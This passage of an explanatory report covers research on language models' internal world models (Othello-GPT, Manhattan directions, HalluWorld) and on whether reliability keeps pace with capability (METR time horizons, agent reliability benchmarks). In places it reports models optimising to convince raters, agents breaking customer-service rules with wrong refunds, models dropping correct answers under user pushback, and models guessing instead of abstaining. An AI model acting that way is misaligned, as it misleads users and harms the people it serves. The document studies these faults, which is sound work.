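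Predicting the next token is a task in which success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human ratings adds a task that involves the world, because raters reward true answers. A false answer is then a failure even if it is a likely continuation. But raters reward what looks true to them, and people sometimes prefer answers that contain untrue statements, so training might give the model the task of convincing people. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that a system can represent something without being accurate, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. That is right, but it doesn't settle which task the training gave the model. Automatic checks make the task clearer, because whether a program produces the required output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

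### What images, tools and action add

The octopus argument covers only systems trained to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and that code can include partial evidence of what it means, such as tests that state what a program should output for a given input. Developers now commonly train models on images, human ratings and automatically checked answers as well as text, so the argument doesn't apply directly to these models.

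Philosophers disagree about how much images contribute. Harnad's solution was to link words to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such a link connects words to pictures inside the system but leaves open how the pictures connect to the world. They discuss CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match photographs with captions, and argue that nothing in its training gives it a function involving the world. This conclusion is debatable, because a caption can be wrong about what a photograph shows.

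Giving a language model a body doesn't automatically help either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that the robot carries out. But the language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the body irrelevant to what the model's words mean. They contrast SayCan with a program in a virtual room that looks at an unfamiliar object and receives the text "This is a dax". The program is later told to pick up a dax, and training rewards it if it takes the right object. By the same reasoning, giving a finished model a search engine provides new information but doesn't change how training connected its words to things, whereas training it on whether its actions worked would.

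### Finding a game board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, and nobody gave the network the rules or any information about a board. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy chose an illegal move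 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes, which are small programs trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal activity. They recorded this activity during many games and trained probes to tell from it whether each square was empty, black or white. On positions held back from training, the best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to a network with random weights, so the trained network was supplying most of the information.

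A probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out, the researchers intervened by changing the network's activity mid-calculation until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one white disc turned black. If the network uses its record of the board, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board.

The intervention brought the network's predictions much closer to the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give results for 1,000 test positions, counting as errors both the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it included. Measured against the altered board, it made 2.7 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for positions that no legal game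 could reach, which the network can't have memorised.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't record discs as black or white, but as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This explains why the simplest type of probe, which only adds up activity with fixed weights, had done badly. A black disc counts as "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so no fixed weighting can identify it on every turn. When they asked for "mine" and "yours", the simple probe's accuracy rose from 75% to over 99%. They could then change a disc's owner with a single addition in each layer,

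$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where *x* is the network's activity, *d* is the direction that stands for the new owner, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This left only 0.10 errors per position.

Othello-GPT's internal record of the board only partly explains how it chooses moves. In the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one that completed this record. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Altering the record still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably used both the record and the shortcut, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel methods to add two numbers.

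Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and found that the models represented it in very similar ways.

These results are strong evidence that a network trained to continue sequences can learn more than which items tend to follow which. They also show that the octopus doesn't have to memorise endless replies if it can work out the situation that produces them. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. Its rules have no exceptions, and 20 million games are a great deal of evidence about 64 squares. The list of moves also completely determines the board, whereas ordinary writing leaves out most of the situation it describes.

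### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether the world implied by a network's output is coherent. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, and the networks learned to give directions that were almost always valid. But the networks often failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place, with the same onward journeys available, as a network with a correct map would. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others.

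A test of ordinary journeys won't reveal a false street that those journeys never use. A network trained on the shortest routes gave far more invalid directions when forced to take detours.

An Othello network trained on random games did much better on the same tests than one trained on championship games. Random play leads to strange positions that good players avoid, so it covers more of what the rules allow. The amount of data may matter too, since Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games. Their own championship network chose an illegal move 5% of the time.

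In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered the law behind them. By Newton's law, the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance *r* is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *G* is a constant. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very accurately, and then trained it a little further to predict the forces. The formula that best described its force predictions made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb for the task it was trained on. Its training didn't require more than that, because one can extend an ellipse without knowing what causes it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

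Both studies used networks trained for a single purpose. They show that a network can predict accurately without a sound internal model, but not what a large language model has learned about Manhattan or gravity from text about them.

### Scoring models against a known world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested general-purpose language models in three small worlds where a program can establish the facts. One is a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods, one is a chess position, and one is the record of a software agent's work on a Linux computer. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the true state of the world, so the term here includes mistakes of reasoning.

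The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models with reasoning switched on. The chess test has no questions about insufficient evidence, because the position is always fully known.

| World and model | What is visible now | What happened earlier | Causes and consequences | Whether the evidence is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Grid, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
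| Chess, GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Chess, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – |
| Linux, GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| Linux, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 |

In the grid, both models were nearly perfect on questions about what was visible and much worse overall on causes and consequences, though not on every level. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes in predicting which floor tiles would be passable later in a flood, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43% of the time. The other worlds don't follow this pattern. In chess, GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.6 was often wrong even about the visible position. Those questions take more than reading the board, since they ask, for example, whether another piece defends a given piece. On the Linux records, the hardest task was recognising that the evidence didn't settle the question.

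A wrong answer in these tests doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the chess questions wrong with reasoning switched off and 0.3% wrong with it on. It evidently knew the rules both times but needed intermediate steps to apply them. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. On questions about consequences in the grid, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time without reasoning and 25% with it.

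The models also relied too much on written descriptions of the world. In one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 28% of the time without a notice board and 42% of the time with one that correctly stated the rules. Reasoning models often made fewer errors when they moved through the grid themselves than when they only read a record of the same journey, although errors could increase on long tasks and on questions about earlier events.

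### Which disputes can a test settle?

Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that a language model's text couldn't be grounded in a model of the world because of what its training data lacked. Othello-GPT shows that this kind of training doesn't rule out an internal model. Researchers need to test one subject at a time to find out how much of the world a particular language model represents, and how coherently.

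Harnad's version of the grounding problem is also largely testable. He proposed that a system's symbols are grounded if the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things they refer to, and a model that accepts photographs can take such a test. He added that passing wouldn't guarantee that the system has subjective meaning, but he thought no test could come closer.

The octopus argument is harder to test, as Bender and Koller's own discussion of translation shows. They considered systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who accepts the second explanation can apply it to every other task, and then no score counts as evidence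 of meaning.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations. This can work only if people agree on what to look for. Piantadosi and Hill would count the right relations between internal states as at least part of meaning, but someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the things themselves would still consider the question open. Both sides could agree on every measurement of a model that counts Ana's pencils correctly and still disagree about whether "pencil" means anything to it.

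## Do these faults shrink as models become more capable?

Several of the faults that critics found in GPT-3 are gone from newer models. Others, such as succeeding at a task on one attempt and failing it on the next, are shrinking more slowly than average scores are rising. Some, such as guessing when the model doesn't know the answer, depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable it is.

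### What people expect

Scott Alexander accepted his bet in 2022 because the mistakes on critics' lists kept disappearing as models grew. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks models complete 50% of the time and those they complete 80% of the time have been getting longer at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents inside the company that are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

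Others think at least some faults are built into the method. Gary Marcus took Apple's 2025 puzzle results as decisive evidence of this. Song and colleagues (2026) make the milder claim that some failures are fundamental, meaning that they stem from how models work. Such failures can still become rare.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability and reliability are separate properties, and that reliability has improved much less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses companies' internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real tasks that models can complete reliably.

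All of these views allow average scores to rise, so they are hard to distinguish by those scores. The useful evidence is whether a model fails the same tasks each time and whether anyone can predict which tasks it will fail.

### How much more models can do

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Many of the questions are flawed, but that can't explain a ninefold rise.

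METR's measure, the time horizon, expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. The method works like this:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or security attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts the same tasks several times, with tools.
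3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success for each human completion time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

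The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### From half the time to nearly always

A model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so people who depend on the result need a stricter standard, such as the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

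Those two figures are enough to estimate the rest of the curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, *b* comes to about 0.8. The formula then puts its 90% horizon at about nine minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough guide to how demanding the standard is.

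By the same formula, if the horizon became ten times as long and *b* stayed the same, the failure rate on a 25-minute task would fall from 20% to about 4%. On this account, models do become more reliable as they become more capable, but a tenfold increase in the horizon reduces failures only about fivefold.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the 2025 paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the running-total experiment, where tiny gains in accuracy per step made much longer tasks possible.

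A model with a 50% success rate can still perform consistently on many individual tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model's average success rate was near 50%, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

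### How solid are the horizons?

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this much too cautious.

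*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's horizon at the stricter 80% standard is 25 minutes, which falls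 within this range, where a slight improvement in a model can add many minutes.

### Twenty-four months of reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and a simulated customer asks for refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

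They measured four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether five runs of the same task produce the same result, similar actions and similar costs. The temperature was zero for every model that allows users to set it.
- Robustness is how much accuracy survives paraphrased instructions, changed data formats and tool failures, which the researchers introduced at a rate of 20%.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence, which it states from 0 to 100 after finishing, matches its results.
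- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do. GPT-4o judged the violations.

An agent's score for consistent results is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks, where *p* is its success rate on each one.

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Its true consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A second agent always passes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its consistency is 1. The first agent might fail any request, but an airline could give the second the four kinds of request it handles and send the fifth to a person.

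(Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are. By chance, an agent with an 80% success rate will often get five successes in a row, which count as perfect consistency. Its average measured score would be 0.49, and even an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0.)

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are easier to do consistently because they allow few sensible actions, while GAIA's open-ended web searches can go wrong in many ways. Most of the leading models also handled reworded airline requests well, but several lost a lot of accuracy on reworded GAIA tasks, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

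### What the overall score hides

The overall score rose only slightly, partly because of how the researchers calculate it. The score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three parts of robustness, resistance to tool failures and to changed formats, were already close to the maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The consistency of an agent's results counts for only one-ninth of the score. Another ninth measures whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, which an auditor might care about but most customers wouldn't.

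The researchers also left safety out of the total because an average could hide a rare disaster. Safety was one of the dimensions that improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Calibration improved markedly, so newer models estimate how often they succeed more accurately. But on GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

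Consistency improved little, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that the formula counts an agent that reliably fails as consistent. The table shows the true consistency of an agent with the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Consistency | Chance of five successes in a row |
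|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

An agent that improved from 20% to 80% would be far more useful, but its consistency would be the same. Agents can therefore become much more useful even if their consistency stays flat as accuracy rises. The better agent would still have only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times in a row.

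Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability will ensure reliability only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it. The table shows a more gradual relation, since above 50% each gain in accuracy also makes this kind of agent more consistent. But the airline example supports their main point, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ completely in how predictable their failures are. Anyone choosing between them needs to measure both accuracy and predictability.

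The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and it predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, which gives some reason to expect further gains, but reliability again improved less than accuracy.

### One success in fifteen

The gap between best and typical performance is clearest in research tasks that take many hours. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether an agent could come up with a new method and make it work. They took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's own solution, but kept the data and the older methods that the solution was meant to beat. The agent then had 12 to 24 hours to improve on the older methods.

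An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's published solution. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and usual results. The GPT-5 agent's best attempt suggests that it could do publishable research, but a single run would probably have produced nothing useful. Common problems included impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak ideas and running out of context.

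In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied whether such failures are systematic or erratic. They divided a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Across the tasks and leading models they measured, the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more erratic than smaller ones in several settings, but not all.

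If training removes consistent mistakes first, larger models may make fewer errors overall, but most of the remaining errors will be erratic. Erratic errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones by voting or repeated attempts, as the million-step Tower of Hanoi solution showed, provided that each attempt takes little time and computing power or a program can recognise a correct one. A 24-hour research project rarely meets the first condition.

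### Tasks without an answer key

METR's time horizons may overstate models' ability on everyday work because its test tasks have clear instructions and checkable results. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models may improve fastest on them.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI published on its own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They also completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' performance on METR's test. The estimated length of task that the models could complete 80% of the time on METR's test was 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the internal figure for Google.

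The size of that gap is doubtful. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on another index into horizons. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower an 80% horizon a great deal. If one task in ten were impossible, for example because the request left out essential information, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

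Other evidence, which doesn't depend on that conversion, supports the same conclusion. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, one of Rabanser's co-authors, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

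The newest models have the same difficulty. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The trial measured the quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether the models were inconsistent or just not good enough.

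### A better model that made more false claims

A more capable model can also make more false claims. In April 2025, OpenAI published results for its reasoning models on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly, up from 47% for o1, but it gave false answers to 33%, up from 16%. According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones.

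The figures only partly support this. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o3 did answer more of them, leaving about 8% unanswered compared with about 37% for o1. But about 36% of o3's answers were false, compared with 25% of o1's. The extra questions o3 attempted were probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

The rise didn't continue. On another set of short questions, the later GPT-5-mini gave far fewer false answers than o4-mini, a small model released alongside o3. The improvement came mostly from GPT-5-mini leaving many more questions unanswered.

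### Faults that went, faults that linger and faults that training sets

The faults that have nearly disappeared in the strongest models mostly involve short, clear tasks. GPT-4 solved 15 of the common-sense questions that GPT-3 had failed. When researchers re-ran Apple's test with truly irrelevant clauses, the models lost almost no accuracy. Short stories by the best models now contain very few contradictions. If these errors had been built into the method, further training and longer reasoning shouldn't have removed them.

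Errors that depend on many steps or on the exact form of a request have been more persistent. Meaningless text in front of a question still made GPT-5.5 fail more often on some questions, though it harmed GPT-5.4 more, and typing errors clearly lowered GPT-5.4's scores. Together with the results on consistency, these findings suggest that reliability doesn't soon follow from high average ability. Newer models usually do somewhat better, so the findings don't show that error rates have a lower limit.

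Other faults don't closely follow capability. When users objected to correct answers, Claude 4.5 abandoned far more of them than GPT-5.1 did, although Claude had answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers more often than its predecessor. When they failed to answer a question correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer rather than no answer far more often than Gemini 4 Argon, which answered fewer questions correctly overall. Larger models were less truthful in early tests, but this trend reversed once developers trained models to be helpful and honest.

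Developers can reduce faults of this last kind without a more capable model, by rewarding abstention or by training a model to hold to a correct answer. Training can also make these faults worse by accident, as it did in the models trained to be warmer. A newer model therefore won't necessarily guess less or resist pressure better, even if it scores higher on every test of ability.
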